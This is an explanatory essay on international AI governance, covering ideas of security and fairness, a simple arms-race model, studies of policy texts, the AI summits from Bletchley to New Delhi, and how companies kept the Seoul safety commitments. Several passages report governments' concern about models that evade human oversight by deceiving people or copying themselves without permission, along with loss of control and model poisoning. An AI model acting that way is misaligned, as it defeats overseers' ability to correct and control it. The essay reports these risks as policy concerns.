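# Shared security and fairness in international AI governance: what the terms mean and what they oblige states and companies to do

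## What shared security and fairness can mean

International AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and institutions through which governments, international organisations and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental document on AI only in 2019 (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation that 193 countries signed. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. There are now also AI summits, new United Nations bodies, a World AI Cooperation Organization that China promotes, and American rules on who may buy advanced chips.

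Two aims recur across most of this activity: AI should be secure for everyone, and its rules and benefits should include everyone. Governments disagree considerably about what these aims mean. An American official who blocks a chip sale to China does so for security, while a Chinese diplomat who protests against the block appeals to both security and fairness. A minister from a small island state who asks for computing time also appeals to fairness, but wants something that neither of the other two has offered.

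### Four ideas of security

Under collective security, all members of a system promise to act together against any state that attacks another, even if the attacker is one of their own. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) lists this first among the organisation's purposes, calling for "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace and acts of aggression. Members must be able to identify an aggressor, which is often impossible in cases involving AI. The source of a cyberattack may be unknown, and a laboratory accident has no aggressor. The term is also beginning to take on other meanings. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, is about joint research and information-sharing against technical attacks on AI systems, such as model poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), which is useful work but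 involves no promise of mutual defence.

Common security starts from the premise that rivals cannot get rid of each other. The Swedish politician Olof Palme chaired an independent commission of politicians from NATO, Warsaw Pact and non-aligned countries, which began work in 1980, when arms talks had stopped, and reported in 1982. Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, told the UN General Assembly that no country can defend itself against a nuclear attack. However many weapons a country acquires, its people remain vulnerable, so military superiority cannot make them safe, and opponents "can survive only together". On this reasoning, states should give up the search for superiority, accept parity, and keep negotiating despite other disputes, because arms talks are not a reward for good behaviour. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asia-Pacific security terms, lists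 six principles from the commission's report, including every nation's right to security and limits on the quality as well as the number of weapons. The idea still has advocates, including the Olof Palme International Center, International Peace Bureau and ITUC (2022), which published a successor report forty years later.

Palme's argument depends on the fact that there is no defence against nuclear weapons. AI probably resembles them in this respect for some dangers and not others. If a model that escapes its developers' control would harm every country no matter who built it, the argument applies almost unchanged. The case for parity is weaker if better AI lets a state protect its own networks, because superiority then provides some safety.

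Alliance security is security for a group of partner states, which they keep partly by denying capabilities to others. NATO is the familiar model, though in AI policy partners rely more on denial than on the promise of mutual defence, selling chips to each other and withholding them from rivals. Defenders of alliance security reply to Palme that parity is unwise with a government that will break the agreement, and that a lead held by states that trust each other may be safer than an even race. This approach deliberately leaves states outside the alliance less secure.

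Human security concerns people rather than states. The United Nations Development Programme popularized the term in its 1994 *Human Development Report*, which counted hunger, disease and political repression as threats alongside war. When a government buys AI for surveillance, the state may become more secure by its own account while a dissident who lives there becomes less secure. The dissident has no claim to protection under collective, common or alliance security.

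### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one side's defensive preparations look offensive to the other. Suppose state A, after attacks on its hospitals, trains a model that finds flaws in software, and uses it to repair its own. The same model could find flaws in state B's power grid. B can see that A has the model but not what A intends, so B trains one too. A's analysts then see a rival with a new offensive capability and ask for a stronger model. Both states have spent money and are more exposed than before, although neither wanted to attack. *Common Security* notes that this dilemma can lead to war without anyone having planned one.

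Suppose two states, A and B, each assign a value of 3 to both holding back, 2 to building alone, 1 to both building, and 0 to holding back alone. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3p to A, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. So A holds back only if 3p > p + 1, which means p > 1/2. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other will probably build. Inspection can prevent this by giving each side grounds to raise p.

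Now suppose that a lead brings profit or military advantage, so that building alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always larger than 3p. A builds even if it is certain B will not. Trust and inspection no longer suffice, and A will hold back only if breaking the agreement brings a penalty greater than 1 or keeping it brings a reward greater than 1. The nuclear bargain, in which states renounce the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, includes such a reward. Competitiveness, the aim of keeping or gaining an economic or strategic lead, can therefore change what sort of agreement would work.

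The model leaves out a lot, most obviously companies, which may build regardless of what their government prefers. But it distinguishes states that would stop if they could trust each other from states that would continue even then, and diplomats describe both situations in the same language.

### Five ideas of fairness

Equal voice is procedural fairness, meaning that every state, or everyone affected, takes part in making the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes this as real participation in setting the agenda, negotiating rules and writing standards. As evidence that such participation is missing, the paper cites an index of 40 countries, only 6 of which had signed all five main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country that did not sign may not have been invited, or may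 have refused, as the United States and the United Kingdom did at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) makes the firmer point that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and implementation, even though companies and civil society groups take part in many forums. It also notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums.

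A vote on AI governance is of limited use to a country without engineers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) traces weak participation to unequal education, research capacity and infrastructure. Benefit sharing addresses this by giving countries AI systems, money, profits or compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models). A government can receive all of these without having any say over the terms, and vice versa.

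Capacity building, meaning help with the skills, data, institutions and infrastructure that a country needs to use, test and govern AI itself, lies somewhere between the two. Its meaning also varies more than that of any other term in the field. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) found four versions in four forums. In APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, the example is Korea helping Peru with its AI strategy. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a literacy campaign for more than five million people. African Union ministers called for a continental group of experts, and the G20 of large economies wants lighter rules for small firms. A donor could keep a promise of capacity building by providing any one of these, yet give the recipient none of the help it expected.

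Differentiated duties make burdens fair by placing heavier obligations on those with more capability or responsibility. Climate treaties work this way, and an AI treaty could do the same by requiring safety tests only from the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An old objection, which Palme put to the General Assembly in 1982, is that there cannot be one set of rules for rich countries and another for poor ones. A treaty can meet this objection by placing the duty on anyone who trains a model above a certain size, rather than on a list of named countries. That is a single rule, even if only a handful of companies ever meet the condition.

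Many governments also claim a right to develop their own AI. The official principles of China's Global AI Governance Action Plan include respect for sovereignty, a development orientation and open cooperation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) identifies these as the plan's main emphasis, in contrast to forums that select members by shared values. The African Union's 2022 data policy framework rests on a similar idea, that a state should control the data its own networks generate or carry. The right to develop AI could mean only that others must not interfere or, more ambitiously, that they must supply the chips. Either way, it conflicts with proposals to cap the size of models, because a cap would keep latecomers behind the leaders.

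Non-discrimination, like human security, protects people. Under ASEAN's guide, those who deploy AI should make sure that algorithmic decisions do not worsen existing discrimination, and G20 culture ministers have called for training data from many languages and cultures. This kind of fairness is separate from fairness between states, because a government with an equal vote in every international body can still run a welfare system that wrongly flags one ethnic group for fraud.

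### Does justice between states demand redistribution?

The dispute over benefit sharing has roots in an older one in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) does not apply this principle globally, though many readers had expected Rawls to do so. In that book, the parties to the agreement are peoples rather than individuals. They owe each other respect for independence, treaties and human rights, and they must also assist societies too burdened to sustain decent institutions. Transfers under this duty end once a society can run its own affairs, however large the remaining gap in wealth.

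Rawls's main reason was empirical. He thought a country's political culture and institutions do more to make it rich than its resources do. He also offers a thought experiment in which two countries start out equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as rich as the second. Taxing the first country to benefit the second seemed plainly wrong to Rawls.

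Charles Beitz had argued for the opposite view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He held that the principle about the worst-off should apply to all persons everywhere, because nobody deserves the oil or ore under their feet, and because trade and investment bind countries into a scheme of cooperation much like a single society. Critics who share Beitz's view object to Rawls's example of the two countries because a child born in the slower one chose nothing. Thomas Pogge made a different argument in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), which is that rich states uphold rules that foreseeably keep people poor. For instance, the rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. In his view, the rich therefore owe reform and compensation for harm, which is a stricter duty than aid. He proposed a dividend on the use of natural resources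 to pay for it.

None of these books is about AI, but each implies a position on it. A follower of Rawls could support generous capacity building until a country can test and regulate AI for itself, and also fair terms of trade, but would oppose a permanent share of AI profits. Beitz's argument favours the permanent share, and it fits AI rather well, because a single model may depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, minerals from several continents and text from around the world. A follower of Pogge would examine the rules before the money: who writes the technical standards, how patents and licences work, and whether export restrictions fall on countries that threaten no one. A levy on compute would be the natural counterpart of his resource dividend.

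The positions also depend on different facts. Rawls's conclusion is weaker if countries fall behind in AI because others control the chips rather than because of how they govern themselves. Pogge's is weaker if the rules do little harm. The quickest way to tell the positions apart in a policy document is to check whether help ends once the recipient reaches some level of capability, as it would under Rawls's view.

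### What studies of policy texts have found

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how far the common vocabulary reflects common aims. The largest collection, at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, has 1,041 documents. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) covers 714 of them, dated from 2016 to March 2024, of which 363 are from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the United Nations. *Pragmatic pluralism*, by Turobov and colleagues, covers the other 327 documents and press releases, dated from 2015 to 2024, of which 99 are from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. For both papers, a language model helped to label themes, people reviewed the results, and a network analysis showed which themes go together.

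All four forums in the smaller dataset share ten priority themes, including education, gender equality and climate. Drawing on both datasets, Turobov (2026) concludes in *Beyond the AI arms race* that international bodies agree on what AI governance must achieve and differ only on methods. Turobov calls this functional equivalence, meaning that different mechanisms produce the same outcome. The main example is transparency, for which APEC relies on officials who deliberate before deployment, ASEAN on notices to users, and the African Union on explanations that fit local culture. (The article gives the number of bodies as nine but lists eight, which matches the two datasets.)

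There are reasons to discount this somewhat:

- The themes are broad. "Policy development" and "digital transformation" are two of the ten, and it would be hard to write about AI policy without touching on them. On security there is less overlap: cybersecurity is among the fifteen most frequent themes for ASEAN and for none of the other three forums.
- Turobov attributes the convergence to shared problems, not negotiation, and stresses that the West does not control these forums. But the G20 drew its AI principles of 2019 from the OECD's, so some of the agreement is copying.
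- Nobody measured outcomes. A notice that an AI system made a decision does not by itself let anyone contest the decision. Turobov and colleagues even count free data flows and national control of data as functionally equivalent, while conceding that no single framework could contain both.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025 to see which words appear near "safety". They scored each pair of words by how much more often the two appeared within the same fifteen-word window than chance would predict. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they never appear apart. For the Chinese texts, they used *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

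| Texts | Closest neighbour of "safety" | Score | Windows in which both occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | health | 0.517 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments regulate different things under one name. In their reading, Europe regulates a product that needs a certificate, the United States regulates an engineered system that should perform reliably, and China regulates a part of the social infrastructure that must not disturb public order. On this view, coordination fails because the governments are not regulating the same thing.

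The European and Chinese results look reasonably solid, but the American one does not. Each mention of a word falls into fifteen overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly fifteen windows in the American texts, so it occurs only once. The same is true of "reliability", the second-ranked word. "Safety" itself occurs only 26 times in the American texts, compared with 154 times in the European ones. The paper gives no count of documents, and one of its American sources is Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States may well take an engineering view of safety, but these results are weak evidence for it.

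Other comparisons find partial agreement. Golpayegani and colleagues hand-coded six texts from international bodies and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. They describe the use of terms like "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI as "same terminology, different values", though 8 of the 13 documents in their full collection come from the EU. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes a study of 200 American and Chinese policy documents that found common ground by comparing regions instead of whole countries, for example California and Montana with Guangdong and Qinghai. The amount of agreement found seems to depend a lot on the unit of comparison. Local officials in both countries who want jobs and data centres may have more in common with each other than their national governments do.

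Studies of this kind can show what governments choose to publish, which ideas they connect, and how both change over time, but not why. A ministry that believes in inclusion could write the same sentence as one that wants African votes at the United Nations, and public collections rarely include military plans. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal and not its enforcement, but still argue that the word patterns they found undercut explanations based on great-power rivalry. That seems too strong, because two governments can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips. The burdens a government accepts, such as spending, inspections or lost sales, are better evidence of its intent.

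### When a goal becomes an obligation

An obligation is a commitment that names who must do what. Six things separate it from a goal: whom it binds, the verb, the quantity, the deadline, the check, and the sanction for a breach. Here are two invented clauses on the same subject. The vague one reads:

> Participants should endeavour to broaden access to AI for developing countries, as appropriate.

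The exact one reads:

> From 1 January 2028, each Party whose companies operate more than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute shall give universities in low-income countries free use of 1 per cent of that compute every year. An independent auditor shall publish the figures each March. A Party that falls short shall pay the market price of the compute it failed to provide into a common fund within six months, and shall have no vote until it has paid.

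| Element | Vague clause | Exact clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | "Participants" | Parties above 5 per cent of world compute |
| Verb | "should endeavour to" | "shall give" |
| Quantity | none | 1 per cent of compute, every year |
| Deadline | none | from 1 January 2028 |
| Check | none | independent auditor, each March |
| Sanction | none | payment, and loss of vote |

Under the exact clause, a Party whose companies run a million chips would have to provide the use of ten thousand, and anyone could check whether it had done so. No one could ever show a breach of the vague clause. The exact wording also reveals choices that the vague wording hides. It shares benefits and differentiates duties, but gives the universities no say in what sort of compute they get. It also has loopholes, since a company might move its data centres to a subsidiary elsewhere, but lawyers can at least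 argue about these and negotiators can close them.

How exact a clause is and whether it is legally binding are separate matters. The vague clause would commit no one to anything specific even in a ratified treaty, while a company could adopt the exact one as a voluntary pledge that journalists could check. "Shall endeavour" is an intermediate case, since it requires effort but not a result. Legal form mainly determines who can take whom to court. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, the OECD and UNESCO recommendations address governments and are not binding, whereas an EU regulation directly binds companies in the European market. Natorski describes what states negotiate on AI as soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

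Vague texts can be defended because they attract signatories that exact ones would deter, and because they can become firmer commitments later. Turobov points out that the OECD's principles were non-binding in 2019 and had become a common reference for national strategies by 2024. This shows some influence, but a reference in a national strategy still falls short of an enforceable duty.

### Five questions for every case

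Five questions apply these distinctions to any summit declaration, institution, law or proposed treaty.

1. Whose security is at stake, and against what? The answer may be all states, rivals together, an alliance or individual people, and the danger may be a hostile army, a criminal or the technology itself.
2. In which sense is the arrangement fair? Equal voice, benefit sharing, differentiated duties, a right to develop AI and non-discrimination can each be present without the others.
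3. Who owes what to whom? This is the place to look at the verb, the quantity and the deadline, and at whether companies have duties or only governments do.
4. Who checks, and what follows a breach? In the two-state example, inspection was enough to stop a race only while neither side stood to gain from a lead.
5. Where does competitiveness enter? It may appear openly, as a stated aim, or show up in an exemption, a threshold just above a country's own companies, or an empty chair at the signing.

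## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each produced a declaration that governments could sign or decline, and none is legally binding. The subject has changed considerably. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, whereas the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration, but both endorsed the New Delhi one a year later.

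### How the wording changed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. China and the United States both signed. The signatories distinguished deliberate misuse from loss of control, in which a model acts against human intentions, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They described many of the risks as international by nature, which makes security against them a shared concern. They also assigned frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. In principle, this gives those developers a greater duty than others, but the signatories only encouraged companies to be open about their plans. They welcomed policies that could help developing countries strengthen their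 AI capacity, and wrote that collaboration "should endeavour to engage and involve a broad range of partners as appropriate".

The Seoul summit produced two main texts, both included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published online by the Australian government. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which remains the most specific description of AI's dangers in the summit series. They recognised a severe risk where a model could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to define thresholds for such risks with companies and researchers,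 and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The statement also has a full section on inclusivity, which covers sharing benefits equitably, AI education, joint research with developing countries and including those countries in governance discussions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China signed neither text but returned to sign in Paris.

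The Paris text is titled Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Only three sentences deal mainly with safety. In them the signatories commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity. The statement no longer mentions biological weapons or loss of control, and it omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss. It covers market concentration, energy use, jobs, gender equality and linguistic diversity instead. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI" to support projects in data, compute, talent and audit. Participants also reaffirmed a commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue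 on AI Governance.

The New Delhi Declaration, on the site of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about adopting AI. Its endorsers recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and voluntary measures led by industry, but the only specific danger they name is AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. The text uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "governance", "human rights", or the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement, "inclusive" and "sustainable".

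| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Gravest danger in the text | catastrophic harm from frontier models | chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | harm to information integrity | demand for energy and resources |
| For developing countries | capacity building | education, joint research, a part in governance | capacity building, public-interest platform | affordable access, open-source AI, skills |
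| Next step on safety | research network | thresholds for severe risk | work on transparency | voluntary collection of tools |

### The refusals in Paris

According to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, the American government never set out its reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. The best evidence from the time is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he opposed an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Vance also warned that countries which chose cheap AI from an authoritarian supplier would be chaining themselves to a master. This argument appeals to alliance security, but it also promotes American AI. Alliance News, in *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025), mentioned reports that the United States had objected to the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive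 AI".

A later speech makes those reports more plausible. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation in New Delhi, complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" that become excuses for bureaucracy. Climate and equity are roughly what "sustainable" and "inclusive" refer to. But Kratsios was not explaining the Paris decision, so the connection is still an inference.

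The British government agreed with much of the Paris summit statement but did not sign it, because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) added that British negotiators had tried and failed to get text that balanced opportunity with security. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the security argument in a letter that July. Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on work, so it had no general objection to the summit or its themes.

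Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The government may have objected to what the French hosts left out. Signatories at Seoul had named cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are national security questions, but the Paris text omitted them. A note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the Paris text to civil uses of AI, but it describes this as the approach of the previous summits too, so the limit alone does not explain the omission. The complaint about governance is also fair, because the signatories called only for "a global reflection".

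Neither country was avoiding a legal duty. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states had approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

### Seven pillars and their voluntary initiatives

India organised the New Delhi Declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. Each pillar has at least one initiative, which the endorsers mostly "take note of".

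| Pillar | Initiative | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | a framework for access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | successful uses of AI for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | links between research bodies that pool their capabilities |
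| Access for social empowerment | a platform without a name | exchange of knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | guidance for governments on training |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | guiding principles; a playbook on infrastructure | guidance on energy-efficient systems |

The access charter is the closest of these to benefit sharing. It is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources", but the declaration names no provider and specifies no amount of compute or money. The Trusted AI Commons may be more useful, because a regulator in a small state could adapt one of its benchmarks without waiting for a donor, provided it has the engineers. The science network helps participating institutions, and its value will largely depend on whether well-equipped ones join. Endorsing all seven pillars does not oblige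 a government to do anything.

The number of endorsers depends on the date. When India released the declaration on 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) gave 91 in the second half of March. The foreign ministry's list is the longest, with 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It has three more names, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, than the copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are all on the ministry's list. Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on it. Their absence is odd for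 a text about access for poorer countries, but it does not necessarily mean they refused to endorse it.

The summit had almost no effect on the declaration's wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February. It differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar ("complimentarily" became "complementarity", for example) and the list of endorsers. If Indian negotiators softened the text to win US support, they did so before that date. The long list of endorsers is therefore weak evidence of equal voice, because a country can sign a text it had no part in writing.

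### Why both governments endorsed the later text

Neither government seems to have published a reason for endorsing. An obvious explanation is that New Delhi asked less of them than Paris had.

*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) interprets the US endorsement in New Delhi as a sign that Washington may accept soft commitments while still opposing legally binding international rules. But the Paris statement was also non-binding, so legal form cannot explain why Washington rejected it and then endorsed the New Delhi text. The content had changed more than the form. By signing in Paris, the United States would have reaffirmed support for the UN's Global Dialogue, which Kratsios cited a year later as a forum with an "atmosphere of fear". It would also have made priorities of sustainability and of avoiding market concentration, in a market that American companies lead.

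None of this is in the New Delhi text, which has passages on national sovereignty, wide adoption and affordable access. These were also the themes of Kratsios's speech. He had come to promote American exports, and announced new finance for developing countries that import American AI and a corps of volunteers to help them use it. On 20 February he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the next day his government was among the declaration's endorsers. The two positions are consistent because the declaration contains no global governance. A text in favour of spreading AI places little burden on the United States, which sells the most advanced chips, and could well help its sales.

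This explanation does not fit the United Kingdom well. If the UK objected to the Paris text because it contained too little on governance and national security, it should have objected even more to the New Delhi text. The later text has nothing on global governance, and on security it mentions only "potential security aspects". Either the UK had changed its standard, or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete.

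Some evidence suggests that the standard had changed. A few days after the summit, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the conversation at Bletchley had been "very insular, elite", with about 250 people discussing very long-term questions (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He welcomed the new attention to harms that people experience now, such as those to children online. Before the summit, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) had described the UK government's aims mainly as growth and investment. It also announced support for computing in Cape Town and for 40 African languages, as part of a £58 million programme. A government with these aims had good reason to endorse the Indian text, whatever it had wanted a year earlier.

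Other governments' choices probably mattered too. Britain could refuse alongside the United States in Paris, but every G7 member endorsed in New Delhi, so Britain would have been the only one to reject a document that required nothing of it. This would explain the change without any shift of principle, but no official has confirmed it. A member of the committee asked Narayan about rumours that hopes of a technology deal with Washington were distancing Britain from other countries. He replied that he had also been meeting ministers from Australia, France, Norway and elsewhere.

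### What companies promised at Seoul

The most exact promises in the series came from companies. At Seoul, sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from a database of AI policies, each company would:

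- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could do so;
- publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

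Suppose a company sets its threshold at "substantial help to a novice in making a pathogen", and tests show that a new model gives such help. The company can train the model to refuse, or filter its answers. If tests show that people can still get around these measures, the company must hold the model back. Compared with the declarations, this is a real obligation because it specifies who must act, uses firm language and sets a deadline. But the company decides what "substantial" means, runs the test and judges the result. The text does not provide for an outside inspector with a right of entry, and it sets no penalty.

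There was already some reason for doubt. Around the Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to provide access by April 2024.

In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least one component, among them Meta, Mistral and xAI. More companies published frameworks later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, shows twelve companies with a published framework and six signatories without one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency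 Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones. By late 2025, about 60 per cent had kept their promise to publish, which was the easiest to check, though some did so late.

A published framework can still be weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the main point of the Seoul promise. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

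Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Their criteria also come from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. A comparison with the AI companies' own best practice avoids that problem. A framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Missing science therefore does not explain most of the gap between 18 and 54 per cent, since at least one company had already made each of the commitments needed to close it.

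Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Once one company has released a model with a dangerous capability, a second company that releases the same capability adds no risk by its own measure. The whole industry's standard can then fall to that of its least careful member, even if every other company follows its own framework.

Lord Clement-Jones, a British peer, argued in June 2026 that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. His criticism is right about accountability but otherwise a little harsh. Over half of the frameworks counted in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) date from 2025, the year of the deadline, which suggests that the promise had some effect. Legislators have since used the frameworks too. Stelling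 and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law may reward vagueness, because a company is less likely to breach a framework that commits it to little.

Companies made different commitments in New Delhi, including one to work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that AI serves poorly, with flexibility over methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. TIME noted that the official text did not overtly mention what earlier summits had tried to coordinate.

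### Did inclusion displace safety?

The declarations, read in order, are open to the criticism that inclusion pushed safety out. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, however, approved of the move in Paris away from the "AI safety" framing, although their title, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, shows that they were not satisfied with the result. Kratsios went further and argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy.

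This argument has some merit if safety rules impose fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up in Nairobi cannot. But the Seoul thresholds applied only to frontier models, which no company in a poor country was building. The thresholds could still affect poor countries indirectly, for instance if they led a developer to withhold an open model that local companies would have used for free.

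Others reply that safety helps development. A health ministry might buy a model to advise nurses in a language with little training data. If no one has tested it in that language, the ministry may sensibly refuse to use it, or may withdraw it after the first serious error. Money for testing would then speed up adoption. The New Delhi endorsers accepted a version of this argument when they called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" to AI's benefits. Narayan told the committee that people too often see innovation and safety as a trade-off, and even Kratsios named lack of trust as one of two main limits on adoption in the United States.

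However, no one in this debate has offered measurements. Kratsios listed finance and technical skills as the additional barriers that developing countries face. If he is right, testing will bring little adoption where a ministry cannot pay for the model.

The reply also covers only part of what Bletchley and Seoul meant by safety. Testing whether a model gives sound advice in Amharic is useful to the country that does it, and the Trusted AI Commons and the language benchmarks could both support such work. Preventing a frontier model from helping someone build a biological weapon falls mainly to a few developers and their governments, and it benefits everyone, including the countries with the fewest hospitals to cope with an outbreak. The later declarations dropped this second kind of safety, and poorer countries did not obviously gain anything from that.

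It is also unclear whether inclusion displaced safety. The ministers at Seoul covered both at length in one document, so one need not crowd out the other. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, safety and the language of inclusion both receded, and Kratsios attacked them as obstacles to building. Adoption and trade took their place. Brookings described the New Delhi summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for the host alongside the declaration. Work on frontier risk continued outside the declarations, through national safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its latest edition in New Delhi.

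## The United Nations forum, scientific panel and proposed fund

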